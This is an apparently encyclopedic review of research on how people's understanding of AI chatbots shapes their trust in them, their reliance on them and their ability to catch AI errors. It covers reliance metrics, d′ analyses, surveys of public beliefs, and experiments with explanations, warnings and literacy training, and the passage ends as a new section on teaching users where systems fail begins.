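# How understanding of AI systems affects users' trust, reliance and safe use over time

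## What trust, reliance and understanding mean and how they are measured

Trust in artificial intelligence is a user's expectation that an AI system, or the company behind it, will serve the user's purpose when the user cannot fully check that it does. Psychologists, engineers and computer scientists study this trust because most people who use AI cannot inspect the systems they use. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine or a contract sees the answer, but not how the system produced it or how often it gets such questions right. Opacity is users' lack of access to facts about a system that would help them judge how far to rely on it.

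When people can't see how an AI system works, they act on what they believe about it, and those beliefs affect whether they follow its answers, check them or stop using it. Understanding AI better could make their use safer by helping them tell good answers from bad ones, but it could instead raise or lower their opinion of every answer alike.

Trust is an attitude. Reliance is the behaviour of following an output, adapting it or handing over a task. Understanding is knowledge of the system, including the user's mental model, which is a working picture of what a particular system does, how it works and where it fails. AI literacy is a broader kind of understanding that combines knowledge of how AI in general works and fails with skill in using and evaluating it.

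Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot whether she needs a visa to change planes in Toronto. She understands the chatbot well enough to know that it may repeat a rule that has since changed, and she would rate her trust in it at three out of ten. But she relies on its answer completely, because her flight leaves in two hours and the consulate has closed. Her brother has a faulty mental model of the chatbot. He trusts it highly because he thinks it looks up every answer in a government database, but he doesn't rely on it for visa rules because the airline has already emailed them to him.

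In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), a study using interviews and think-aloud sessions, students trusted AI answers little but relied on them heavily. They trusted human experts more but consulted them less. Their trust seemed to depend on what they thought the source knew, and their reliance on how easy the source was to approach. Interviews cannot establish how common this pattern is, but they do show that trust ratings are a poor substitute for records of what people do.

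### Origins in research on automation

Much of the vocabulary comes from work on autopilots, alarms and factory controls. Parasuraman and Riley, reviewing that work in 1997, used "misuse" to mean relying too much on automation and "disuse" to mean neglecting it. They traced much disuse to false alarms, which teach operators to ignore alarms. They used "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the people who must work with it.

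In current usage, overreliance means following incorrect output or delegating what the user should not delegate. Underreliance means rejecting or not seeking correct output that would have helped.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, gave examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They placed it in a sequence taken from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions and intentions lead to behaviour. Other factors can stop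 trust from leading to reliance. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

Their review also set out calibrated trust, a concept that earlier automation researchers had begun to develop. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's reliability on the task at hand. Overtrust exceeds what the system can do, and distrust falls short of it. Lee and See added resolution, which is how finely a person's trust separates different levels of capability. A user who rates a chatbot's reliability at seven out of ten for every task may be right on average. But if the chatbot summarises documents almost perfectly and often invents court cases, that user's trust has poor resolution and will help little in deciding which answers to check.

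### The advice-taking experiment

Researchers study reliance directly with a design borrowed from older work on human advisers. A participant first judges a case for which the experimenter knows the correct answer, such as whether a hotel review is genuine or fake. The participant then sees the AI's answer and may keep or change their own. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people follow AI advice at the right times, and 20 of them used a design of this kind with two or more steps.

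If a participant ends up agreeing with a correct AI, the advice may have changed her mind, or she may have already known the answer. Researchers can tell which happened only from the answer she gave before seeing the advice.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore set aside every case in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. When there are only two possible answers, each remaining case has one party right and the other wrong. From these cases they computed two rates:

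- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with an initially wrong user and a right AI in which the user switches to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with an initially right user and a wrong AI in which the user holds firm.

Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and not following it when it is wrong, so a perfect user would score 1 on both rates. Schemmer and colleagues did not expect anyone to achieve this, because some AI errors are random and users can't detect a pattern in them. Users also seldom get ground-truth feedback, which is outside information on whether the system's answer was right. Participants in this experiment received feedback on two practice reviews but not on the sixteen that counted.

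### Scepticism and discrimination

An invented example shows why both rates are necessary. A user disagrees with an AI in 50 cases. The AI is right in 40 of them, and the user switches to its answer in 32. The user is right in the other 10 and keeps their own answer in 4. Relative AI reliance is 32/40, or 0.8, and relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 0.4. The user ends with 36 correct answers out of 50.

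Then the user reads a warning that AI makes mistakes and works through another 50 cases with the same mix. This time the user switches to the AI's answer in 20 of the 40 cases where it is right, and keeps their own answer in 7 of the 10 where the AI is wrong. Overreliance has fallen from six cases to three. The number of correct answers has also dropped, to 27, but a researcher who looked only at the cases with wrong advice would call the warning a success.

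The user has certainly changed, and signal detection theory gives a way to describe the change. Engineers and psychologists developed this branch of statistics for tasks such as picking out a faint signal from noise. It separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from the person's general readiness to say yes. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to AI by treating the acceptance of right advice as a hit and the acceptance of wrong advice as a false alarm. Discrimination, the ability to tell right output from wrong, is then

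d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is about 0.84. A d′ of zero means that the user accepts right and wrong advice equally often. The response bias c measures the user's general readiness to accept advice and is minus one half of the sum of the same two z-scores. The user tends to accept advice when c is negative and to reject it when c is positive.

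Before the warning, the hit rate is 0.8. The false-alarm rate is 0.6, since the user gave way to wrong advice in 6 of 10 cases. This gives a d′ of 0.84 − 0.25, or about 0.59. After the warning, the rates are 0.5 and 0.3, and d′ is 0 + 0.52, or about 0.52.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, user initially wrong (40 cases): user switches | 32 | 20 |
| AI wrong, user initially right (10 cases): user holds firm | 4 | 7 |
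| Relative AI reliance | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Correct outcomes out of 50 | 36 | 27 |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.55 | 0.26 |

The user's bias has shifted from accepting output to rejecting it, while discrimination has barely changed. This is general scepticism, in which the user accepts less output whether it is right or wrong. If the user had instead become better at spotting errors, so that the rates became 0.8 and 0.7, d′ would have risen to about 1.37 and the user would have finished with 39 correct answers.

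Scepticism can also help. If the mix is reversed, so that the AI is right in 10 of the disagreements and wrong in 40, the same warning raises the user's score from 24 correct answers to 33. Berger and colleagues derive from their model the general rule that taking more advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can do harm when the person is more accurate. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) adds that how suspicious a checker should be depends on how common errors are and on how harmful a missed error is compared with a needless correction.

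With only ten cases of wrong advice, one more firm answer after the warning would have raised d′ from 0.52 to 0.84. Experimenters therefore pool many people and cases before they draw conclusions.

A claim that a course, label or warning improves reliance needs evidence that users have become better at telling right output from wrong. That evidence can be a higher d′, or a gain on one rate without a matching loss on the other. A fall in trust is not enough, and neither is a fall in overreliance by itself.

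### The distinction in real experiments

The test can change how we interpret a published result. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 100 participants judged hotel reviews with plain advice from an older kind of text classifier. Their relative self-reliance was 71.9%, which the researchers took as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But their relative AI reliance was only 29.6%. This means participants switched to the AI's answer 29.6% of the time when it was right and 28.1% of the time when it was wrong, which gives a d′ of about 0.04. Participants seem to have mostly kept their first answers, whatever the AI advised.

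Berger and colleagues reanalysed over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people and found that they were somewhat better at telling right advice from wrong. The ten datasets ranged from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting faked videos, and came from studies published between 2019 and 2024, so the advisers were mostly older systems. When the AI's answer differed from theirs, people adopted it in 34% of cases where it was right and kept their own in 80% of cases where it was wrong. Taken at face value, these pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.43 and show a strong lean towards rejecting advice. This lean reduced people's accuracy, because the AI was right more often than they were in these disagreements.

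In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) tested a warning similar to the invented one. Their 131 participants sorted images alone, then sorted the same images in a later session with advice supposedly from an AI. The advice's accuracy started at about 90%, fell in steps to 45%, and then recovered. Some participants read neutral instructions, and others read instructions to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the advice. Peters and Scharlau computed d′ for the sorting itself, so the change in d′ measures how much the advice helped people sort. It rose by 0.89 in the neutral group and by 0.85 in the cautioned group. The cautioned participants gained less from right advice, and any protection against wrong advice was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect was in the same direction as in the invented example, but far smaller.

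An overall score for appropriate reliance can rise without evidence that users have become better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised this score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on whether participants followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice.

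### Limits of the measures

Most studies measure trust by asking people about it. One item in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reads "How much do you trust the AI system?" Answers to such questions are only loosely related to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between participants' stated reliance on an AI and how often they followed its recommendations was .425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation between people. Schemmer and colleagues found average trust of 4.45 out of 7 without explanations and 4.40 with them, even though participants who saw explanations switched to correct advice noticeably more often.

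Behavioural measures of trust also have problems. The *Humanlike AI Design* study also used an investment game in which a participant receives 100 points and chooses how many to send to an AI. The experimenters triple the amount sent, and the AI decides how much to return. They also told participants that the AI's goal was to maximise its own points. A participant could reasonably send nothing and still trust the same system's information about train times, so the game probably measures expected generosity better than expected accuracy.

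Self-reports of AI literacy have a similar weakness. In the studies pooled in *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026), self-ratings barely correlated with test scores. Tests measure knowledge more directly, but Verí points out that someone may know a great deal about AI and still rely on it poorly.

The two reliance rates and d′ avoid self-report, but they need tasks with a single right answer and a clear moment of decision. Conversations with chatbots often have neither. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes how a user may accept one sentence of a reply and reject the next, or adopt the chatbot's framing of a problem while ignoring its recommendation. It proposes tracking how much of the system's text remains in the user's final version, and judging reliance by whether users reach their goals, if necessary weeks later.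 *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer. Without one, researchers cannot compute a false-alarm rate for advice such as a suggestion to leave a marriage.

Even where a right answer exists, scoring each decision by its outcome can mislabel sensible behaviour. In *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a research synthesis from Microsoft, Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu repeat an example in which a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. An unsure person does well to follow that AI, but outcome scoring counts the decision as overreliance in the rare case that the AI is wrong. The alternative is to grade the user's strategy by how accurate the AI was likely to be, which requires knowing its accuracy on that kind of task. Definitions of correct reliance also vary. Passi and colleagues include cases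 where the user agrees with a correct AI but already had the answer, whereas Schemmer and colleagues leave them out, so figures with nearly the same name may not be comparable.

The participants and study conditions are another reason for caution. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed used lay people or online crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Schemmer and colleagues paid a bonus of 12 cents for each correct answer, far less than a doctor or patient has at stake when the advice concerns a diagnosis.

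## What users believe about AI and how those beliefs relate to reliance

Users usually decide whether to rely on an AI answer before they can find out whether it is right, so they have to guess based on their mental model of the system. They see some of its outputs, infer how competent it is in general, predict how well it will handle a new task, and decide whether to check what it produces.

Suppose the owner of a small shop has asked a chatbot to rewrite three letters to suppliers, and all three came back better than her drafts. She concludes that it is good at business matters. Then she asks it whether she must charge sales tax on delivery fees. She thinks it has a 95% chance of being right. A mistake would cost her $400, and looking up the rule herself would take half an hour, which she values at $25. If looking it up would reveal any error, checking is worthwhile when

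chance of an error × cost of the error > cost of checking

On her estimate the left side is 0.05 × $400, or $20, so she doesn't check. If the chatbot gets one in five such questions wrong, the left side is $80 and she should have checked. She reasoned correctly about the costs but mistakenly treated three good letters as evidence of the chatbot's accuracy on tax law. Most people would make this decision by feel, but they can make the same mistake.

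In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of mental model. A functional model covers what a system does and how to use it, while a structural model adds an understanding of how the system works. Structural knowledge has helped people supervise simpler machines. Rismani and colleagues cite research on adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. Drivers who understood its operating logic were better at overriding unsafe behaviour than drivers who knew only the controls.

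It's harder to reason this way about a chatbot. The shop owner could learn that hers writes tax answers the same way it writes letters, by producing likely text, and still not know how often it gets delivery fees wrong. For that, she would need its record on tax questions.

### What the public thinks chatbots do

Many people misunderstand how AI chatbots produce answers. The Searchlight Institute, a think tank, asked Americans what happens when someone asks a tool like ChatGPT a question. According to *How do people think AI works?* (2026), 45% answered that it looks up the exact answer in a database, and 21% that it follows a script. Only 28% chose the correct answer, that it guesses the next words from patterns it has learned. On another question about AI, college graduates and frequent users did better than others, and older respondents tended to think that programmers had written its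 rules.

People who believe a chatbot looks up answers in a database have reason to trust a precise figure or a full citation, because they would assume somebody had entered it. But a system that generates text can describe an invented court case in as much detail as a real one. The database belief isn't always wrong, since many chatbots now search the web before they answer. Users who know that chatbots generate text can't tell from that alone which subjects a chatbot handles badly. These consequences are conjecture, because the survey figures do not connect people's beliefs with what they do.

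People also disagree about how much of a mind these systems have. Imagining the Digital Future (2025), a research centre at Elon University, surveyed users of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. It found that 39% said the model they used most shows a capacity to think and reason at least some of the time, and 25% said it acts as if it makes moral judgements. In the same survey, 23% said they had made a significant mistake or bad decision by relying on information from an LLM. These percentages don't show whether the users who credited the model with reasoning were the same ones who made the mistakes.

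### Generalising from a few answers

Even users with no particular theory of how chatbots work will generalise from the answers they have seen. This works well with people, because someone who can do calculus can nearly always do long division. An LLM's abilities do not always group together in the same way, so one impressive answer is weaker evidence that it can handle easier questions.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected about 19,000 examples of how people generalise from what a model got right or wrong to how it would do elsewhere, across 79 kinds of task. People generalised in consistent, predictable ways. But when mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them. People had more reason to be confident in a stronger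 model, and they extended that confidence to questions it could not answer. The models tested are now old, so the results are weak evidence of where current systems fail.

Users may also misjudge whether a particular answer is correct. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed people a model's answers with its explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They compared these judgements with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to each answer. People overestimated the accuracy of the answers, and their judgements distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's internal confidence did. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy. The model's internal confidence therefore contained useful information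 about accuracy that its ordinary explanations didn't convey to users.

People who overestimate an AI system's ability do not necessarily correct the mistake by using it. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, had 246 people in the United States solve 20 reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test with ChatGPT's help. Participants' average guess of how many problems ChatGPT would get right alone rose from 16.5 before the task to 17.7 afterwards. ChatGPT averaged 13.65 when the researchers ran it alone 100 times. A few people must have typed impossible numbers above 20, which inflates the average guesses, but the guesses also rose in the groups whose answers show no sign of this.

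Participants were not told whether the solutions were correct as they worked, so they could assume that all twenty were correct because they were fluent. The experience made their beliefs less accurate.

### Presenting AI as a machine, a tool or a companion

If beliefs about AI drive reliance, changing those beliefs should change reliance. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in two experiments, reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. In November 2024, they randomly assigned 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of computing to watch one of three short videos or no video. All three videos had the same introduction, narrator and explanation of how LLMs learn from data. One then explained how LLMs produce text, another described the tasks LLMs suit, and the third presented LLMs as possible social companions with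 intentions of their own.

Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much LLMs have each of 40 mental capacities. The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. It raised ratings for cognitive capacities such as remembering things (5.00 against 4.47) and for emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62). Hardly anyone in any group thought LLMs had bodily capacities.

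Viewers of the companion video, however, rated their trust in LLM output at 4.31 out of 7, lower than the 4.77 from people who saw LLMs presented as tools. At least in this experiment, people could come to see an LLM as more like a person without thinking it was more accurate.

In August 2025 Chen and colleagues repeated the procedure with 604 new participants and added a test of reliance. Participants answered eight hard factual questions, each with two possible answers. Before answering each one, they read a response from an invented chatbot called Theta. Theta was right half the time, and half of its responses contradicted themselves. For example, when asked whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, it might say that they can and then that the authorities have banned diving there completely.

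The companion video again raised people's ratings of the LLM's mental capacities, but it had no clear effect on reliance. All four groups gave the same answer as Theta between 74.4% and 76.6% of the time. The machine video made a difference only when Theta contradicted itself. People who watched it agreed with 57.1% of the inconsistent responses, compared with 62.3% for all participants.

This doesn't show that participants got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because Chen and colleagues made the inconsistent responses right as often as the consistent ones. Rejecting more of the inconsistent responses would not by itself produce more correct answers. Overall, participants agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong (79.7%) than when it was right (70.7%), though this difference could be due to chance. The machine video seems to have made people more responsive to inconsistency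 as a warning sign. Whether this helps depends on how well contradictions predict errors in the systems people actually use. Participants also didn't give an answer before seeing Theta's, so the figures mix people it persuaded with people who already agreed.

The beliefs were not very stable. Among people who had watched the five-minute companion video, those who had not yet worked with Theta, an unreliable chatbot, rated LLMs' cognitive capacities at 5.83, while those who had answered eight questions with it rated them at 5.41. Working with Theta might therefore undo some of the video's effect, although Chen and colleagues measured only immediate effects.

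### Explaining how a writing assistant works

Rismani and colleagues tested the effect of structural knowledge in a task where users had to catch errors. They recruited 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants and randomly assigned them to one of two videos. Both videos showed how to request suggestions from a writing assistant and steer it with instructions. The longer video (about nine minutes, compared with four) also explained that an LLM generates candidate sentences from the text already on the page and that the software filters them before the user sees any.

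Participants then had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer service job. Whenever they pressed the Tab key, the assistant offered up to five suggestions for what to write next. The researchers put a grammar or spelling mistake in two of every five suggestions. They expected people who understood the system better to accept fewer of the flawed suggestions and to write letters with fewer errors.

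The longer video improved people's understanding, as measured by a short quiz. But its viewers wrote letters with more errors per word, as counted by the grammar checker Grammarly, a moderate difference (0.67 standard deviations). They also accepted more of the faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters. The groups requested, accepted and edited suggestions at similar rates, and raters found no difference in the relevance, flow or tone of the letters.

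Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation made the assistant seem more competent, which led people to rely on it too much. In support of this, people who saw the longer video rated the assistant as easier to use, although the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The explanation may also have drawn their attention to the content of the suggestions and away from the spelling. It covered how the assistant produced text but gave no particular help in finding its mistakes. Most participants in both groups noticed that the suggestions contained errors, so they had the basic fact they needed.

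The experiment is too small to establish that explanations do harm. Two thirds of the people who saw the shorter video were native English speakers, compared with 42% of those who saw the longer one, which matters in a test of grammar. The researchers found no sign that this difference explained the result, but a check on 48 people has little statistical power. The result was also reversed in their pilot with eight people, where 11% of the suggestions accepted by people who knew how the system worked contained errors, compared with 22% for the others. The experiment is better evidence against the assumption that people who understand a system will automatically supervise it well.

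### Knowledge and willingness to use AI

Other researchers measure what people already know about AI and compare it with what they want or do. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), Tully, Longoni and Appel surveyed 301 people online, and 64% predicted that people who know more about AI would want to use it more. They also surveyed 36 executives at a European insurance company, all of whom said they would aim new AI products at knowledgeable customers.

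Tully and colleagues found the opposite in most of seven studies. One study compared countries using an index of AI skills, training and jobs. The other six gave people a multiple-choice test of 17 or 25 questions instead of relying on self-ratings. The researchers define receptivity as a person's inclination to use AI or to have it carry out tasks.

| Sample | How they measured receptivity | Who was more receptive |
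|---|---|---|
| 27 countries | Agreement with four statements about AI products | Countries with lower literacy |
| 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use a chatbot for written assignments | People with lower literacy |
| 401 online workers | Reported use of AI tools in the past six months | People with lower literacy |
| 1,006 US adults, matched to the population | Preference for AI over a human on five tasks | People with lower literacy |
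| 1,000 online participants | Agreement with four statements about AI products | People with lower literacy, by a small margin |
| 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a human on 26 tasks | People with lower literacy, with a smaller gap on objective tasks |
| 1,006 members of a consumer panel | Preference for AI over a human on ten tasks | Depended on the type of task |

The effects were modest. Among the undergraduates, willingness to use the chatbot was 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale for each extra correct answer on the test. Two students whose scores differed by ten answers would therefore differ by half a point.

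The link reversed in the consumer panel. Tully and colleagues built ten pairs of tasks, each pair from the same line of work. One task in each pair seemed to require distinctly human traits, such as having beliefs or a sense of humour, and the other did not. For news reporting, the two tasks were writing an opinionated editorial and checking facts. Participants were split into two groups, and each group judged only one type of task.

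Participants who answered five more questions correctly on the literacy test had a weaker preference for AI on tasks like the editorial, by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, but a stronger preference for it on tasks like fact-checking, by about 0.4 points.

Tully and colleagues attribute this pattern to a sense of magic. A person who doesn't know how software could write a funny story may be amazed that it does, and want to use it for that reason. Someone who knows about training data and pattern matching is less impressed. People with lower scores did agree more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems magical". In the sample of 1,000, they also rated AI as less capable and feared it more, so a higher opinion of AI doesn't explain why they were more receptive to it.

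Seeing AI as magical probably explains only part of the link between knowledge of AI and preference for it. In the sample matched to the US population, each extra correct answer was associated with a 0.10 lower preference for AI, and perceptions of magic accounted for between 0.01 and 0.03 of that difference. Tully and colleagues measured these perceptions and preferences in the same survey, so enthusiasm for AI could have made it seem more magical.

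Tully and colleagues advise companies to consider marketing AI to less knowledgeable customers by "promoting an aura of magic" around it, though they add that companies should not exploit such customers. Such marketing would attract people through a poor mental model of AI. However, the study does not show that receptive people over-rely on AI, because it did not test whether the AI would have done any of these tasks well. Preferring it may have been a good or bad choice. Some of the data is also old. The country survey dates from late 2021, and the undergraduates judged a sample of writing from an early version of ChatGPT.

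### Knowledge and self-assessment

People who use AI also need to judge how well they are doing with it, because they have little reason to recheck work they think is nearly perfect. In the law school test experiment, Fernandes and colleagues asked participants how many of the 20 problems they had solved correctly with ChatGPT's help. Participants estimated 16.5 on average but had solved 13.0. That was better than the 9.5 people averaged without AI in an earlier study, but slightly worse than ChatGPT alone. About 59% of participants described working in a way that the researchers classed as high trust, such as copying in each question and taking the answer.

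AI may not have caused the overestimation. In a second experiment, Fernandes and colleagues promised extra pay for accurate self-assessment and included a group who worked without AI. People with ChatGPT estimated their score at 17.1 and scored 13.3, while people without it estimated 13.6 and scored 9.7. Both groups overestimated their scores by nearly four problems, so ChatGPT raised scores and estimates by about the same amount.

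Participants in the first experiment also rated their own AI literacy. Those who claimed more technical understanding overestimated their scores more, but the correlation was 0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. Two other parts of the literacy questionnaire, on critical appraisal and practical use, had no reliable relation with overestimation. Fernandes and colleagues concluded only that the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of less able people to overrate themselves most, disappeared when people used AI. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* presented the correlation as a reversal of the effect, which goes further than these results support.

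Discrimination, the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones, is separate from overestimation. Participants rated their confidence in their answer after each problem. When a right and a wrong answer from the same person are picked at random, the person was more confident in the right one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI were more confident overall, but none of the three literacy ratings was related to discrimination.

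The self-ratings are a weakness here because someone who generally thinks well of their own abilities will claim both to understand AI and to have a high test score. That would produce the correlation even if knowledge of AI had no effect on anyone's judgement. Verí's finding that self-ratings barely correlate with test scores is a reason to take this possibility seriously. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), too, students' ratings of their own AI skills predicted neither how they managed their use of an LLM nor how well they did on the final task.

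### Trust and appropriate reliance

Pitts, Rani and Mildort (2026), in *Trust and Reliance on AI in Education*, looked at whether students followed a chatbot's good advice and rejected its bad advice. They asked 432 undergraduates in computing courses to predict the output of 14 short programs. For each program, the chatbot gave a recommendation and its reasoning. The researchers had written the recommendations in advance, eight accurate and six misleading.

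Students followed 86% of the misleading recommendations and rejected only 2.4% of the accurate ones. On average, they responded appropriately to 61.8% of the 14 recommendations, only slightly more than the 57.1% (eight of 14) a student would have scored by following every recommendation without reading the program.

Students who trusted the chatbot more had lower scores for appropriate reliance (a correlation of −0.42). Trust may have made them careless, as Pitts and colleagues lean towards concluding. But they measured trust after the task, so failing to notice the chatbot's six errors could also have kept trust high. A student who noticed that the chatbot had misread a loop, for example, had good reason to trust it less by the end.

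Students' self-rated AI literacy had almost no direct relation to appropriate reliance (a correlation of 0.03), but it did affect how closely trust and reliance were related. Based on the published coefficients, among students with low trust, those one standard deviation above average in literacy scored roughly 68%, about four percentage points higher than those one standard deviation below. Among students with high trust, both groups scored about 57%, no better than if they had accepted everything.

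Pitts and colleagues suggest that knowledge of AI helps people who are already cautious, but that even knowledgeable people stop checking once they trust a system. The pattern could also arise because catching errors affects trust. Students who know more about AI may draw stronger conclusions from an error, so catching one lowers their trust more. Measuring trust before the task would help separate these explanations.

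### Why the findings differ

Differences in what the researchers measured explain much of the apparent conflict between the three sets of correlations. Knowledge of AI seems to make people warier in one study, more overconfident in another and no different in the last.

| Study | Measure of knowledge | Outcome | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tully and colleagues | Multiple-choice test | Receptivity to AI | Lower with more knowledge, except for tasks that don't seem to need human traits |
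| Fernandes and colleagues | Self-rating | Overestimation of one's own score | Slightly higher with more technical knowledge |
| Fernandes and colleagues | Self-rating | Telling one's right answers from wrong ones | None found |
| Pitts and colleagues | Self-rating | Appropriate reliance | None overall, with a small advantage when trust was low |

All of these could be true of the same person. An accountant who knows a lot about AI might refuse to let a chatbot write her wedding speech but happily have it match invoices to payments. She might then overestimate how many it matched correctly and be no better than her colleagues at finding the ones it got wrong. Her knowledge would have affected what she used AI for and how confident she was in the result, without making her better at spotting errors.

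The correlations do not show what would happen if people were taught more about AI. People who know about AI differ from other people in many ways. In the study of past AI use, for example, scores on the AI literacy test correlated at 0.51 with scores on a test of history, biology, geography and literature. Tully and colleagues adjusted for these scores and the link between AI literacy and receptivity remained, but they could not adjust for differences they had not measured. They say further research should test whether teaching people about AI changes their receptivity to it.

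To find that out, researchers have to randomly assign who receives the teaching. The study of the nine-minute video on the writing assistant is a small example. The video increased people's knowledge but did not make them better at catching errors.

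## Experiments that teach people how AI works

Researchers have tried to make people's use of AI safer with lessons that range from a one-line warning to 20 hours of training. Some lessons explain how a chatbot produces its answers, while others tell people to be careful or have them practise finding mistakes. In most experiments, a comparison group gets a different lesson or none. The researchers then look at how each group uses an AI system, usually within minutes of the lesson.

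### A short text about ChatGPT

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school to read one of two texts. The longer text explained that ChatGPT works by predicting the next piece of text, described its main limitations, showed screenshots of real mistakes and gave tips on using it well. The shorter text contained only a general introduction to ChatGPT and its strengths. The 19 pupils given the longer text spent an average of 4.3 minutes on it, and the 17 given the shorter text spent an average of 0.9 minutes.

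Straight afterwards, the pupils worked on eight maths puzzles. Each came with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, and half of the solutions were wrong. The pupils first decided whether to use the solution. If they declined, they chose their own answer from four options.

Pupils who had read the full text accepted 48.7% of the wrong solutions, compared with 55.9% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rejected 36.8% of the right solutions, compared with 19.1%. If the text had no effect, a gap this large would appear in only about one experiment in 40 (p = .025).

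Taken at face value, these averages give a d′, which measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, of about 0.73 for the short text and 0.37 for the full one. Pupils who knew more about ChatGPT accepted less of its advice, and most of the extra advice they rejected was right. This looks like general scepticism. Puppart and Aru doubt this because a general aversion to ChatGPT should also have reduced acceptance of wrong solutions. That acceptance did fall by seven points, though with so few pupils the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of about 13.

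The pupils who read the full text reported learning more than the other group about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but little more about its limitations, which they may already have known about. The text also didn't make them spend longer on their decisions. Puppart and Aru attribute overreliance partly to fast thinking, since pupils who spent longer on the wrong solutions accepted fewer of them (a correlation of −0.41). However, pupils who spent longer on the right solutions also rejected more of those (0.35), so in this experiment slower thinking was associated with rejecting both right and wrong advice.

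Earlier results were more encouraging. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced overreliance. Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust the simulated AI systems used in such experiments differently from a real chatbot.

### Warnings and instructions to stay sceptical

A warning is the simplest lesson about AI, and ChatGPT users see one routinely. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested its wording on 186 fourth-year medical students. The students read three cases and chose between two possible diagnoses for each. They then saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis, and could change their answer. A randomly chosen group saw the feedback with a prominent notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information.

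The notice made no measurable difference. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with it and 15.3% of the time without it. They were already ignoring about 85% of the advice, which left little room for a warning to make them more cautious. Kıyak and colleagues also wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, so the result can't show whether the students could tell good advice from bad.

Peters and Scharlau used a stronger instruction in their image-sorting experiment. All participants heard that the AI was very good at the task but might make some errors. Those instructed to stay cautious also heard that some of these errors could be obvious to a person, and that intuition was a useful guide to the rest.

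As the first section described, the cautioned participants improved slightly less with the AI's help than the others did. Correct advice raised their d′ for sorting the images by about 1.4, compared with 1.5 in the neutral group. Wrong advice lowered d′ by 0.64 in the cautioned group and 0.68 in the neutral group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Peters and Scharlau conclude that the instruction to be sceptical made performance worse, but the loss was small and inconsistent. They ran the experiment with two kinds of image, each in a laboratory and online. When sorting geometric shapes, the cautioned group did better than the neutral group in the laboratory and worse online. With images that were either real or AI-generated, the two groups performed similarly. They also accepted nearly the same share of the advice overall (76.8% and 77.8%). It is safer to conclude that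 the instruction did not help. People were told to look out for errors but were given no new way to recognise them.

### Teaching people where a system fails

Even if the shop owner in the previous section had learned how LLMs produce text or read a general warning, she would not have known how often her chatbot got tax questions wrong. Some researchers have therefore tried to teach people which tasks are risky.

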